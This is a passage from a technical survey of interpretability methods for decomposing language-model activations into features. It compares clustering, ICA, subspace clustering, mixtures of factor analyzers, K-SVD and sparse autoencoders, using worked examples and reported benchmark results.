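A 2026 experiment on the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tested whether clusters of activations are interpretable. It used k-means to split a million centred and normalised activations from layer 20 into 64 clusters, then repeatedly divided these in two until there were 2,048. To test whether a cluster was coherent, it gave another language model two sets of 20 text snippets, one from a single cluster and one from 20 different clusters, and asked it which was which. The model was right about 97% of the time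 for clusters and 79% for the latents of a sparse autoencoder, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The sampling probably explains at least part of the gap. The experiment used the 20 best-matching snippets for each cluster or latent. With 64 clusters, each cluster had about 161,000 candidates, so these 20 were the top 0.01%. The autoencoder had 65,536 latents and only about 39 candidates for each, so the 20 snippets were about half of them and included many weak activations. A fairer test would take the same percentile from both.

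Several of the Qwen clusters look like combinations of features. One contained the word "in" after a verb, another "in" in medical texts, and a third "in" at the start of a sentence. An additive model could represent all of these with one direction for the word and others for its context. Swapping a cluster's centre into the network changed the network's output. For example, after a prompt ending in "import java", the centre of a cluster for the token "org" made the model continue with an "org" package name. So the centre carries information the model uses, but the swap replaces every feature in the activation at once and can't show which of them mattered.

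Rumbelow's exemplar partitioning is the most thoroughly tested of these clustering methods. It processes centred and normalised activations one at a time. If an activation is within a threshold distance of an existing exemplar (a stored activation that represents a region), it joins that region. Otherwise, it becomes a new exemplar. The user sets the threshold instead of the number of regions, and the procedure stops when a batch, typically of 16,384 activations, produces no new exemplars. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, this gave between 203 and 20,295 regions, depending on the threshold.

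Rumbelow tested the regions on AxBench, a benchmark of 500 concepts, using an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B. For each concept, Rumbelow used labelled training texts to choose a region as a detector and separate texts to test it. The score is the probability that the detector ranks a text containing the concept above one that doesn't. The best set of regions averaged 0.937, compared with 0.911 for sparse autoencoder latents chosen in the same way and 0.946 for directions fitted directly to the labelled texts. Building the regions took about a thousandth as many activations as training the autoencoder.

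These scores are for the average activation in each region. Using the exemplars instead lowered the best set's score from 0.937 to 0.832. I suspect the averages score higher because of the effect described above, where the features that accompany a concept cancel out over many activations.

In Rumbelow's account, coarse regions follow the strongest feature, and finer ones split along progressively weaker features. She doesn't claim that the method separates an activation into its features. She demonstrated the splitting with prompts such as "40 (blue) red", which contained a number, a colour in brackets and a final colour. At a coarse threshold, the activations at the last token formed three regions, one for each final colour. At a finer threshold they formed six, one for each ordered pair of colours. No threshold produced a region that grouped all the prompts with blue in brackets, regardless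 of final colour.

At the coarse setting, though, the second-nearest region always matched the colour in brackets. Distances to several regions can therefore reveal overlapping features, but they don't sum to the activation or measure each feature's strength.

The regions also depend on the order of the data. Across five runs with different orders, the 20% of regions rated most reliable by Rumbelow's statistic had an average cosine similarity of 0.80–0.83 with their counterparts in other runs, compared with 0.59–0.62 for the 20% rated least reliable. Researchers can compute the statistic from a single run because it uses only the number of activations in a region and how closely they agree.

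### Peaks of non-Gaussianity

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for peaks in non-Gaussianity, meaning directions w for which the distribution of the dot product w·x across the data is least like a Gaussian. A rare feature is zero most of the time and occasionally large, which is far from Gaussian. A mixture of many independent features is much closer to Gaussian, so ICA can find individual features even if they are never active alone.

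In the simplest case, there are d perpendicular features, each active independently with probability θ. The coefficient c_i of feature i comes from a standard normal distribution when the feature is active and is zero otherwise. Let w be a unit vector and write w_i for its dot product with feature i, so that Σ w_i² = 1 and w·x = Σ w_i c_i. The variance of w·x is θ for every w, so PCA can't distinguish the feature directions from any others.

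The fourth power does depend on the direction. Each coefficient has E[c_i²] = θ and E[c_i⁴] = 3θ, because a standard normal variable has a second moment of 1 and a fourth moment of 3. When we expand (Σ w_i c_i)⁴, every term with an odd power averages to zero. This leaves

E[(w·x)⁴] = 3θ Σ w_i⁴ + 3θ² Σ_{i≠j} w_i² w_j²

The last sum equals 1 − Σ w_i⁴, so

E[(w·x)⁴] = 3θ(1 − θ) Σ w_i⁴ + 3θ²

Because the squares of the w_i add up to 1, Σ w_i⁴ is largest when w points along a single feature, in either direction. At θ = 0.1, the fourth moment is 0.30 on a feature, 0.165 halfway between two, and close to 0.03 for a direction spread evenly over many. With 1,000 features, about 100 would be active in each activation, and none would have to dominate. If θ = 1, the first term disappears and the data are Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, so no method could find the features.

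Mean shift with wide bumps also searches for non-Gaussian directions, which is why it could find single features in the example with 1,000 of them. After the data are centred and whitened (rescaled so that the variance is the same in every direction), the terms up to second order in the expansion of the average of exp(κ w·x) are the same for every w. The first terms that can distinguish one direction from another are those with the third and fourth powers of w·x.

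A simple algorithm for finding the peaks of the fourth moment looks much like mean shift, with a cube in place of the exponential:

w ← normalise( Σ (w·x)³ x )

For two features with θ = 0.1 and plenty of data, successive updates take w from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.905, 0.426), then (0.989, 0.146), then (0.9998, 0.018). Here w approaches the first feature because the cube amplifies whichever feature w is already closer to.

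*Complete Dictionary Learning via ℓ⁴-Norm Maximization over the Orthogonal Group* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2019) uses the same idea to find all the features together. The algorithm computes the dot product of every activation with every current direction, cubes these values, multiplies the result by the data, and takes the nearest set of perpendicular directions as the new set. Zhai and colleagues prove that, under the same model of the coefficients and with enough data, the set that maximizes the fourth-power objective is close to the true dictionary, up to order and sign. If there are d linearly independent features that aren't perpendicular, whitening the data first makes them approximately perpendicular. They also point out that, under this model, the fourth-power objective coincides with the kurtosis objective of classical ICA.

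Excess kurtosis is the fourth moment of a centred quantity divided by the square of its variance, minus 3, which makes it zero for a Gaussian. In the example with θ = 0.1, it is 27 on a feature and 13.5 halfway between two. It can also be negative. In the previous section's case that PCA couldn't resolve, where (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (1,1,0) are equally common, it is −2 along e1 and e2 and −1 halfway between them. ICA can find these features if it looks for extremes of either sign, but an algorithm that only maximised the fourth power would return the halfway directions. For a feature that is either 0 or 1, excess kurtosis is zero when the feature is active about 21% of the time, so a method based on kurtosis alone would miss it.

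ICA is an old method, but researchers have rarely used it on large language models. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, argue that part of the reason is practical. They ran FastICA, a standard algorithm, on a million activations from each layer of GPT-2 Small, and it converged on only 2 of the 12 layers when they used the raw activations. It converged on 10 after they divided each activation by its length and accepted a layer once 95% of its components had settled. For layers that still failed, they reran the algorithm with fewer components.

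Annotators could label 142 of 150 components chosen at random from those that had converged in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, 127 of them with high confidence. The labels included single words, phrase patterns, topics and positions in the text. In a paragraph about a trip to the bank, the five strongest components at the word "bank" in one layer of GPT-2 Small were labeled "financial", "place, building", "early document position", "follows 'the'" and "dollar, euro". A clustering method would have had to assign this activation to a single group.

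Liu and Han also measured the excess kurtosis of different directions. Their ICA components scored highest, as expected, since FastICA searches for non-Gaussian directions. The directions learned by public sparse autoencoders also scored well above random ones, although the autoencoders were not trained to find non-Gaussian directions. The autoencoder result supports the idea that interpretable directions tend to be non-Gaussian.

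However, ICA may favour the features that are easiest to label. Liu and Han measured how much preceding text each component needed to activate, and components with higher kurtosis tended to need less (rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50). Many of these respond to a particular word or short phrase, which an annotator can spot immediately. Features that depend on a longer passage are harder for ICA to find and for an annotator to recognise. In benchmark tests that predicted properties of a text from a few components, ICA was competitive with public sparse autoencoders and better than PCA.

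### More features than dimensions

Standard ICA returns at most as many components as the activations have dimensions, so it can't recover a full dictionary in superposition. For GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, the limit is 768 components per layer. Zhai and colleagues leave larger dictionaries out of scope.

In the four-feature example, ICA would miss f4 if the features were active independently, with equal probability and standard normal coefficients. After whitening, the excess kurtosis has three peaks, ignoring sign, which correspond to directions within 2° of e1, e2 and e3, and a local minimum at f4. The other three features all overlap with f4, so the data have extra variance along it, and whitening shrinks that direction. Searching for one peak at a time would therefore find the other three features quite accurately. The version of FastICA that Liu and Han used fits all the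 components together and requires them to be perpendicular after whitening, which moves the three estimates to about 10° from the true features.

In a large random dictionary, most features needn't disappear this way. With d = 4,096, a million features and 50 active on average, the same model gives an excess kurtosis of about 1.2 along a feature and 0.2 along a typical other direction. The peaks remain, but standard ICA could return at most 4,096 of them, and would distort even those by requiring components to be perpendicular. A search without that requirement could in principle find more, but it would need enough data to estimate fourth moments accurately in thousands of dimensions. The calculation assumes that features are independent, which is doubtful for pairs like "Christmas" and "December".

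## Subspace clustering: grouping activations by the features they share

Activations that contain the same k features can point in different directions, depending on how strong each feature is. But they all lie in the k-dimensional subspace spanned by those features' directions, because each activation is a weighted sum of them. In the four-feature example, e1 + 0.1 e2 and 0.1 e1 + e2 are 79° apart, yet both lie in the plane of e1 and e2. The activation e1 + 0.1 e3 is only 8° from e1 + 0.1 e2 but lies in the plane of e1 and e3. Subspace clustering groups activations by subspace, so it puts the first two in one group and the third in another.

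If exactly k of m features are active at a time, each activation lies in one of C(m, k) subspaces, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from m. The four-feature example has C(4, 2) = 6 planes. Planes that share a feature intersect along its direction, so an algorithm that found the planes could then recover the features, even when there are more features than dimensions.

All these subspaces pass through the origin, so it helps to first remove any offset that the activations share. When features are rare, subtracting the average activation removes this offset almost exactly.

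### k-subspaces

The simplest algorithm, k-subspaces, adapts k-means. Here k is the number of subspaces, not the number of active features. The algorithm starts with a guess at each subspace and assigns every activation to the nearest one by perpendicular distance. It then refits each subspace to its assigned activations, using PCA without subtracting the mean, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

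Suppose the algorithm already has the six correct planes and has to assign (2,1,0), which is 2e1 + e2. Its distance is 0 from the plane of e1 and e2, 0.71 from the planes of e1 and f4 and of e3 and f4, and at least 1 from the other three, so the assignment is clear. The activation (1,1,0) is harder to assign because it has two codes, e1 + e2 and √3 f4 − e3, and therefore lies on two planes.

Neither step can increase the total squared distance, so the algorithm always settles, but it can settle on the wrong planes. Any two activations lie on a common plane, so it takes at least three to give evidence for one. According to Elhamifar and Vidal (2012), in *Sparse Subspace Clustering*, the main drawbacks of this kind of method are that it generally needs the number of subspaces and their dimensions in advance, and that the result depends on the initial guess.

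### Sparse subspace clustering

Elhamifar and Vidal's own algorithm avoids the initial guess by describing each activation in terms of the others.

1. For each activation x_i, find weights on the other activations that reproduce it exactly, so that x_i = Σ w_ij x_j with w_ii = 0. Of all the weights that do this, keep the ones with the smallest total absolute value.
2. Build a graph with one node per activation, and link nodes i and j with strength |w_ij| + |w_ji|.
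3. Divide the graph into groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. Spectral clustering does this by computing a few eigenvectors of a matrix built from the links, which give each node a short list of coordinates, and running k-means on those coordinates.

An activation in a k-dimensional subspace can be reproduced by combining only k other activations from that subspace. Combinations that draw on other subspaces usually take more, and minimising the total absolute weight tends to favour combinations of few activations. In the ideal case, links never connect activations from different subspaces, and the number of separate pieces in the graph equals the number of subspaces. For noisy data, the algorithm allows a reconstruction error and penalises it, though Elhamifar and Vidal had no guarantee for that version.

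They prove that the first step works in two situations without noise. In the easier one, the subspaces are independent, meaning the dimension of their combined span equals the sum of their dimensions. If the activations in each subspace also span it, the weights always stay within the right subspace. With 4,096 dimensions and 50 active features, at most 81 subspaces can be independent, and no feature can belong to two of them.

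The second situation only requires the subspaces to be disjoint, meaning that any two meet only at the origin. For activations of length one, the proof also requires the smallest singular value of some set of k activations in each subspace to exceed √k cos θ, where θ is the smallest angle between that subspace and any other. This singular value measures how well spread the activations are, and it is at most 1. Even with perfectly spread activations, two planes therefore have to be more than 45° apart, and two 50-dimensional subspaces more than 82° apart. Two random 50-dimensional subspaces in 4,096 dimensions typically come within about 77° of each other, so they would fail the condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the algorithm may still work when it isn't met.

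Disjointness is the larger problem for neural networks. The subspace for French questions and the one for French recipes share the French direction, so they aren't disjoint. At most 200 sets of 50 features can be drawn from 10,000 without any two sets sharing a feature. In the four-feature example, no two planes are disjoint, since any two planes through the origin in three dimensions share a line.

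Shared features can make the algorithm choose the wrong neighbours. For example, (4,1,1) is 3e1 + √3 f4, but it is also the sum of (2,1,0), from the e1–e2 plane, and (2,0,1), from the e1–e3 plane. With every activation scaled to length one, this wrong combination has a total weight of 1.054. If the only other activations in the correct plane are e1 + 0.1 f4 and 0.1 e1 + f4, the correct combination has a total weight of 1.076, so the algorithm picks the wrong one. More data can fix this, because the correct combination's total falls towards 1 as its plane gains activations on either side of (4,1,1). Activations dominated by e1 remain difficult because all three planes containing e1 are close together near it.

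Some theory covers overlapping groups, but its guarantees are weaker. *Apprentissage de la causalité pour les données longitudinales* (El Bouchattaoui, 2025), a thesis that groups observed variables instead of activations, proves that a related method detects the right subspaces when the groups are disjoint. For overlapping groups, it only bounds the share of misclassified variables.

The number of weights also grows with the square of the number of activations, so a million activations would need a trillion weights. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2017) built the same idea into a neural network in *Deep Subspace Clustering Networks* and needed 5.9 million weights for 2,432 photographs of faces.

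Saini, Devineni and Papalexakis (2021), in *Subspace Clustering Based Analysis of Neural Networks*, applied sparse subspace clustering to the activations of image classifiers. In deeper layers, the resulting graph increasingly linked images to others of the same class. The class with the most weight among an image's neighbours tended to be the class the network predicted. Saini and colleagues take this as a hint that the networks separate classes into disjoint subspaces. That is plausible near the output of a network trained to give each image one label, but these results are weak evidence about layers where many features are active together. The method also groups images without identifying the features they share.

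### Reading features off the intersections

Finding the right plane doesn't determine the axes inside it, the same ambiguity SVD had earlier. Comparing several planes can resolve this ambiguity. The idea comes from sparse component analysis, which tries to separate signals, such as several people's voices, recorded with fewer microphones than people. The sources correspond to features and the microphones to dimensions. If at most one source is active at a time, each recorded vector lies along a single atom, and ordinary k-means can then find the atoms, according to *A Unified Approach to Sparse Signal Processing* (2009). If several sources are active at once, the method has to find the subspaces first.

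Eqlimi, Makkiabadi and colleagues (2020), in *Underdetermined Blind Identification for k-Sparse Component Analysis using RANSAC-based Orthogonal Subspace Search*, set out the counting argument. Each atom belongs to C(m − 1, k − 1) of the C(m, k) subspaces, one for each way to choose its companions. In the four-feature example, that is three planes out of six, as in the earlier uniqueness argument:

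| Line | Planes that contain it |
|---|---|
| e1 | e1e2, e1e3, e1f4 |
| e2 | e1e2, e2e3, e2f4 |
| e3 | e1e3, e2e3, e3f4 |
| f4 | e1f4, e2f4, e3f4 |
| (1,1,0) | e1e2, e3f4 |
| (1,0,1) | e1e3, e2f4 |
| (0,1,1) | e2e3, e1f4 |

Six planes form 15 pairs, and each pair meets in a line. Twelve of the pairs meet along a true feature, three for each feature. The other three pairs meet along (1,1,0), (1,0,1) and (0,1,1), once each. Counting how often each line appears therefore separates the features from the false intersections.

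We can do the same calculation with the planes' normals, the unit vectors perpendicular to them. A feature is perpendicular to the normals of all the planes that contain it. For any three planes, we can add up the matrices n nᵀ, where n is the normal of each plane, and find the smallest eigenvalue of the sum. It is zero exactly when the three planes share a line, and its eigenvector points along that line. The planes e1e2, e1e3 and e1f4 give a smallest eigenvalue of zero with eigenvector e1, while e1e2, e1e3 and e2e3 give 1. Of the 20 ways to choose three planes, four give zero, one for each feature. With noisy planes, we would look for the four smallest values instead.

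False intersections occur only when the atoms involved are linearly dependent, as e1, e2, e3 and f4 are. If the spark of the dictionary exceeds 2k, two subspaces intersect only in the span of their common features.

Eqlimi and colleagues credit Georgiev, Theis and Cichocki (2005) with proving that the atoms can be identified with up to k = d − 1 active features, under suitable conditions on the atoms and coefficients. At k = d, every combination would span the whole space, leaving no smaller subspaces to find. The four-feature example, with k = 2 and d = 3, is at this limit. The spark argument showed that k must be at most d/2 for every activation to have a unique code. It can be possible to find the atoms at larger k because ambiguous activations like (1,1,0) are exceptions when the coefficients vary, and the rest of the data can still reveal the planes.

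The algorithm of Eqlimi and colleagues finds the subspaces with random sample consensus (RANSAC). It picks k activations at random, computes the subspace they span, and counts how many other activations lie within a set distance of it. After enough tries, it keeps the subspace with the most activations nearby, refits it by SVD, removes those activations and starts again. Once it has found the subspaces, it searches their normals in a similar way to find the atoms.

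One test mixed five sources into three dimensions, with two active at a time. Each pair of atoms spans a plane, so there were ten planes, with each atom on four of them. From 2,000 noiseless samples, the algorithm recovered the five atoms with a total error of about 0.00001°, compared with 0.013° and 0.21° for two earlier methods. In further tests with slight noise on the inactive sources, the total error stayed below 0.01°. The approach therefore works well on small problems that match its assumptions.

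### Too many subspaces, too close together

The number of tries RANSAC needs grows exponentially with k, and Eqlimi and colleagues describe the large-scale problem as still open. With only 20 features and three active at a time, there are 1,140 possible subspaces. If all combinations are equally common, the chance that three random activations lie in the same subspace is about one in 1.3 million.

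With 50 active features out of 10,000, the main problem is detecting the subspaces, not speed. Detecting a 50-dimensional subspace takes at least 51 activations with exactly the same 50 active features, because any 50 activations span such a subspace whether or not they share features. Almost no combination of 50 features would occur even twice unless the features were strongly dependent on each other. If the subspaces were known, intersecting them would be promising, since about one pair in five would share exactly one feature.

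Noise can cause grouping errors even when combinations recur. The activation e1 + 0.1 e2 is only 0.07 from the plane of e1 and f4 and 0.1 from the plane of e1 and e3, so noise of that size can put it in the wrong group. Errors are most likely when a feature is weak, because the distance to a neighbouring plane shrinks in proportion to the feature's coefficient. Similar features also make errors more likely, because swapping one for the other barely changes the subspace.

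Errors in the planes then cause errors in the features, often larger ones. If two planes meet at an angle φ, tilting one by a small angle δ can turn their line of intersection by about δ / sin φ. For planes that meet at 5°, a tilt of half a degree can turn the estimated feature by almost 6°.

### Mixtures of factor analyzers

A looser version of subspace clustering can handle language models. It models regions of activation space instead of finding every combination of features. The first section introduced one example, the mixtures of factor analyzers used by Shafran and colleagues. This statistical model dates from the 1990s, and the team believes nobody had applied it to language models before.

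The model describes how each activation could have arisen. It first picks a region i with probability π_i, then draws a short vector z of independent standard normal numbers, and finally computes

x = μ_i + W_i z + ε

Here μ_i is the region's centre, the columns of W_i are its local directions (called loadings), and ε is Gaussian noise that is independent across the entries of x. Within region i, activations have mean μ_i and covariance W_i W_iᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ is a diagonal matrix of noise variances that all regions share. Unlike k-subspaces, this model gives each flat piece its own centre away from the origin, and gives each activation a probability of belonging to each region.

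To decompose a new activation, the model uses Bayes' theorem to compute the probability that it came from each region. It then estimates z within the region. For example, take a region with centre (1,1,0), a single loading w = (0.5, −0.5, 0) and a noise variance of 0.01 in every entry. The activation (1.3, 0.7, 0) differs from the centre by (0.3, −0.3, 0), and the estimate is

z = w·(x − μ) / (w·w + 0.01) = 0.3 / 0.51 ≈ 0.59

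The model therefore rebuilds the activation as (1.294, 0.706, 0), which is very close to the original. But neither of the model's parts is a feature, because the centre is e1 + e2 and the loading adds some e1 and subtracts the same amount of e2.

Rotating the columns of W_i leaves the covariance unchanged, so the data determine only the subspace that the loadings span. Choosing different axes within a region therefore wouldn't help the model distinguish features. Shafran and colleagues treat the whole subspace as the unit of analysis.

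They trained twelve mixtures on two layers of each language model, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions and ten loadings per region. The centres started at the k-means centroids of 4 million activations, the loadings at random values, and the region probabilities at equal values. Gradient descent then adjusted all three to make 100 million activations from The Pile, a large text collection, as probable as possible. Starting the centres at random values took longer and often gave poor solutions. Starting them at randomly chosen activations converged fastest but fit the data worse than starting from k-means.

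Some regions are narrow and others are broad. One narrow region in Llama-3.1-8B centres on the word "National", and its loadings separate sports leagues from committees and historic registers. One broad region covers film and fiction, with loadings for fantasy, television and detective stories. Larger mixtures had more narrow regions. Related regions tend to be neighbours. For 61% of the 670 regions examined, a language model judged that at least one of the three nearest regions had the same theme.

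### What the mixtures can do

Shafran and colleagues tested whether the mixtures can locate a specific variable in a model's computation. The benchmark intervenes on the part of the activation that a method selects and checks whether the model's answer changes as it should. The four variables are a place's continent, language and country, and the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. For both the mixtures and sparse autoencoders, a mask trained on labelled examples selects which parts to use. The last two columns below show supervised baselines. Desiderata-based masking (DBM) selects entries of the activation, and distributed alignment search (DAS) learns its own directions from the labels.

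| Accuracy (%) | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
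| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture beats the sparse autoencoder on all eight tasks, but the comparison favours the mixture. For this test, Shafran and colleagues trained small mixtures, with between 25 and 250 regions, on the benchmark's own training data instead of using the large ones, and they reported results from the best settings.

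It is also unclear how much the division into regions contributes. A factor analyzer with a single region did as well as the mixture on continent, language and country. On answer position it reached only about 35%, far below the mixture. Shafran and colleagues take this as evidence that harder tasks need local regions, but the single region had only as many directions as one region of the mixture. PCA, which also uses one set of directions for the whole space, came within three points of the mixture on Gemma and beat it on Llama.

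The second test was steering, which means changing an activation to push the model's output towards a concept. The mixture method moves an activation x part of the way to a region's centre μ, giving (1 − α)x + αμ, while the standard method for sparse autoencoders adds a multiple of a latent's direction. Shafran and colleagues sampled 250 centres or latents at random for each setting, tried 15 strengths on the prompt "I think that", and had a language model rate the continuations for fluency and for how well they matched the concept. The mixtures' median score was roughly twice that of the baselines on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, where results were weaker in the earlier layer. The mixtures also did better in most settings than difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it. Prompting the model and ReFT-r1,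 a method trained on labelled examples, both did better than all of these.

Part of the gap may come from the concept descriptions. Shafran and colleagues wrote new descriptions for their regions but used existing ones for the autoencoder latents, and a latent with a poor description would score badly even if it steered the model well. As with the Qwen cluster centres, moving towards a centre also changes every feature at once, so success doesn't show that the centre represents a single feature. The mixtures' steered text was also somewhat less fluent, scoring between 0.84 and 0.87 in Gemma's earlier layer, compared with 0.97 for the autoencoder.

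Shafran and colleagues also report that, on average, 96% of the mixture's decomposition was interpretable, weighted by the size of each part, compared with 29% for sparse autoencoders. But the mixture has only two parts, the centre and the offset from it, whereas the autoencoder has many. The criteria also differed, since an autoencoder latent counted as interpretable if its existing description fitted the context, and an offset counted if the activation's neighbours within the region shared a concept.

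Neither method has a clearly lower reconstruction error. According to the paper's text, the autoencoders had the lower error in every setting, but in its table the largest mixture has the lower error in two of the four layers. All the mixtures had clearly lower errors than k-means with the same number of regions, so the local directions capture real structure.

### One region or a sum of features

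The main objection to these models is that they average regions, whereas activations can be sums of features. Suppose one region has its centre at e1, another at e2, and neither has any loadings. The activation e1 + e2 is equally likely to belong to either, so the model reconstructs it as the average of the centres, (0.5, 0.5, 0), which is half the correct length. No assignment can give the full sum, because the probabilities always add up to 1.

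Even such averages should be rare in practice, because the probabilities depend on the total log-likelihood over all the entries of an activation. If one region's log-likelihood is higher than another's by 0.01 per entry, the difference over 4,096 entries is about 41, which makes the odds more than 10¹⁷ to one. Shafran and colleagues describe the mixture as committing to a single region.

The loadings partly address the objection. Within a region, μ_i + W_i z is a sum, so ten loadings could in principle cover all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no features. This would work well if the context determined which features could vary, with one set for recipes and another for legal documents. It works less well for a feature like "French", which can occur in both. The model has to learn a separate French direction for each region, and nothing links them. A region also can't represent an unfamiliar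 combination that requires directions it lacks. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that an activation unlike the training data may be assigned to the nearest region despite a poor fit.

They base their case for regions on evidence that language-model activations cluster by meaning and vary locally in only a few directions, although they span many directions overall. They also argue that dictionaries of single directions are poorly suited to some concepts. A sparse autoencoder may spread a multidimensional concept over many latents, and its design does not group those latents. Researchers can group them afterwards by clustering their directions, but this requires further assumptions. In a mixture, a region's subspace keeps related directions together from the start, and a broad concept such as emotion can extend over several neighbouring regions.

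Low local dimension doesn't favor either view, because an additive model predicts it too. If 50 features are active, changing only their strengths moves the activation in at most 50 independent directions, however many features the dictionary contains.

A better test is whether the same change in the text moves activations in the same direction everywhere. If features add, switching from English to French should move an activation by roughly the same vector in a recipe and in a contract. A mixture allows the two vectors to differ completely. The loadings of the trained mixtures could help check this, but Shafran and colleagues don't report a systematic comparison between regions. They do mention that adding a region's loadings to activations from outside that region often brought out a narrower version of the region's theme. This evidence is only qualitative, but it suggests that at least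 some of the local directions also have related effects outside their regions.

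## Sparse dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders

Unlike a mixture, sparse dictionary learning fits one dictionary to all the activations, so the same French atom can appear in both recipes and contracts. It looks for the atoms f_j, and a code for each activation, that give the smallest total of

½ ‖x − Σ c_j f_j‖² + λ Σ |c_j|

over all the activations. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 cost, the sum of the absolute coefficients, and λ sets how much it counts. The atoms again have to keep length one, because longer atoms with smaller coefficients would lower the L1 cost for free.

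Another version replaces the L1 penalty with a limit of k nonzero coefficients per activation. Finding the best code under this limit is NP-hard even when the dictionary is known, so practical methods approximate it.

### K-SVD

K-SVD, which dates from 2006, is the standard example of the alternation between codes and atoms described earlier. After each coding step it updates the atoms one at a time, as Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) describe in *DB-KSVD*:

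1. Take only the activations whose codes use the atom.
2. Subtract what the other atoms contribute to each of them.
3. Replace the atom with the single direction that best fits what is left, which is the first singular vector, and reset its coefficients to match.

In the four-feature example, suppose the atoms for e2, e3 and f4 are already correct, but the first atom is (0.8, 0.6, 0), which is 37° from e1. Suppose the coding step has also found the right pair of atoms for e1 + e2, e1 + e3 and e1 + f4. Subtracting the other atom's contribution from each sum leaves remainders of (1, 0.75, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (1.115, 0.115, 0.115). The best-fitting direction for these remainders is (0.957, 0.287, 0.036), which is 17° from e1. A second round of coding and updating brings the atom to within 9° of e1.

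For years, the usual objection to K-SVD was that it required too much computation. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) notes that it needs a singular value decomposition for every atom it updates, and *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes such methods as unable to scale to large language models. Valentin and colleagues have since made it much faster. Their version computes the dot products between all pairs of atoms once, so each later coding step needs only a lookup and a vector addition. It also updates many atoms in parallel. They report that these changes cut the running time from weeks to minutes on datasets of millions of activations.

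### Two ways to find a code

The coherence guarantee discussed earlier applies to orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method. At each step, it picks the atom with the largest absolute dot product with the residual, the part of x not yet explained. It then refits the coefficients of all the chosen atoms by least squares, and it stops after k atoms.

For x = e1 + e2 = (1,1,0), orthogonal matching pursuit first picks the inactive f4, because its dot product with x is 1.155, compared with 1 for e1 and e2. Subtracting 1.155 f4 leaves (0.333, 0.333, −0.667), so it picks e3 next, which has the largest absolute dot product with this remainder. Refitting both coefficients gives √3 f4 − e3, the alternative two-atom code from the first section. Both atoms are wrong, but the reconstruction error is zero, so the error can't be used to detect the mistake.

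If the method can pick only atoms with a positive dot product with the residual, e1 and e2 tie for the next choice after f4. Picking e1 and refitting gives the code 0.5 e1 + 0.866 f4, with a squared error of 0.5. A third step adds e2, and refitting gives e1 and e2 coefficients of 1 and f4 a coefficient of 0. Refitting therefore corrects the mistake of picking f4, but only because the method was allowed three atoms when the activation contains two.

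L1 minimisation compares whole codes instead of building one up atom by atom. Among the codes that reproduce x exactly, e1 + e2 has the smallest L1 norm, 2, while √3 f4 − e3 has a norm of 1.732 + 1 = 2.732. L1 minimisation also recovers all six pairs in the example, at any positive strengths, even though the coherence guarantee covers only one active feature.

The usual way to minimise the L1 objective is iterative soft-thresholding. Each pass does two things to every coefficient:

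1. Add η times the dot product between the atom and the current residual.
2. Move the result towards zero by ηλ, stopping at zero.

The step size η must be small enough for the process to converge, and 0.5 works here. With λ = 0.1 and all coefficients starting at zero, the first pass gives 0.45 for e1 and e2, 0 for e3 and 0.527 for f4. The inactive feature f4 again has the largest coefficient, but later passes gradually reduce it and increase those of e1 and e2, because this gives the same reconstruction with a smaller penalty. After several dozen passes, the code settles at 0.873 for e1 and e2, 0 for e3 and 0.046 for f4.

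This code still has two small errors. The active coefficients are too low, a well-known side effect of the L1 penalty called shrinkage, and the coefficient of f4 is not quite zero. Both errors vanish as λ approaches zero, but with noisy data a very small λ would let the code fit the noise.

A faster version called FISTA adds momentum, so that each pass partly continues the previous change. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, note that after t passes the gap between the objective and its minimum is at most proportional to 1/t². They also point out that any coefficient can return to zero in a later pass, whereas a greedy method never removes an atom it has selected.

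### Sparse autoencoders

Running dozens of passes for each of several hundred million activations takes a lot of computation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces them with a single pass through a small network, the encoder:

c = σ(W(x − b) + a)

x̂ = Σ c_j f_j + b

Here W is a matrix of learned weights, a and b are learned offsets, and σ is a nonlinearity that sets many entries to zero. The second line is the decoder, and its directions f_j are the dictionary. Gradient descent trains the encoder and decoder together to minimise the reconstruction error plus, in the original design, an L1 penalty on c. This is the same objective as before, with a different way of finding the codes. The first pass of soft-thresholding from zero has the same form as this encoder, a linear map followed by a shift and a cutoff. The encoder makes only that one pass, but training can choose better weights for it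 than the atoms themselves.

SAEs differ mainly in their activation function σ. A ReLU needs an L1 penalty to make the codes sparse. TopK, which goes back to *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, needs no penalty because it keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold, leaves values above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero. For example, an input of 1.2 becomes 0.7 under a ReLU with an offset of −0.5 but stays 1.2 under a JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5. TopK and JumpReLU therefore avoid most of the shrinkage.

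In the four-feature example, suppose each latent simply takes the dot product of x with its own atom. For e1 + e2, the inputs to σ are 1, 1, 0 and 1.155, and each variant reports f4:

| Variant | e1 | e2 | e3 | f4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with offset −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.655 |
| TopK with k = 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.155 |
| JumpReLU with threshold 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.155 |

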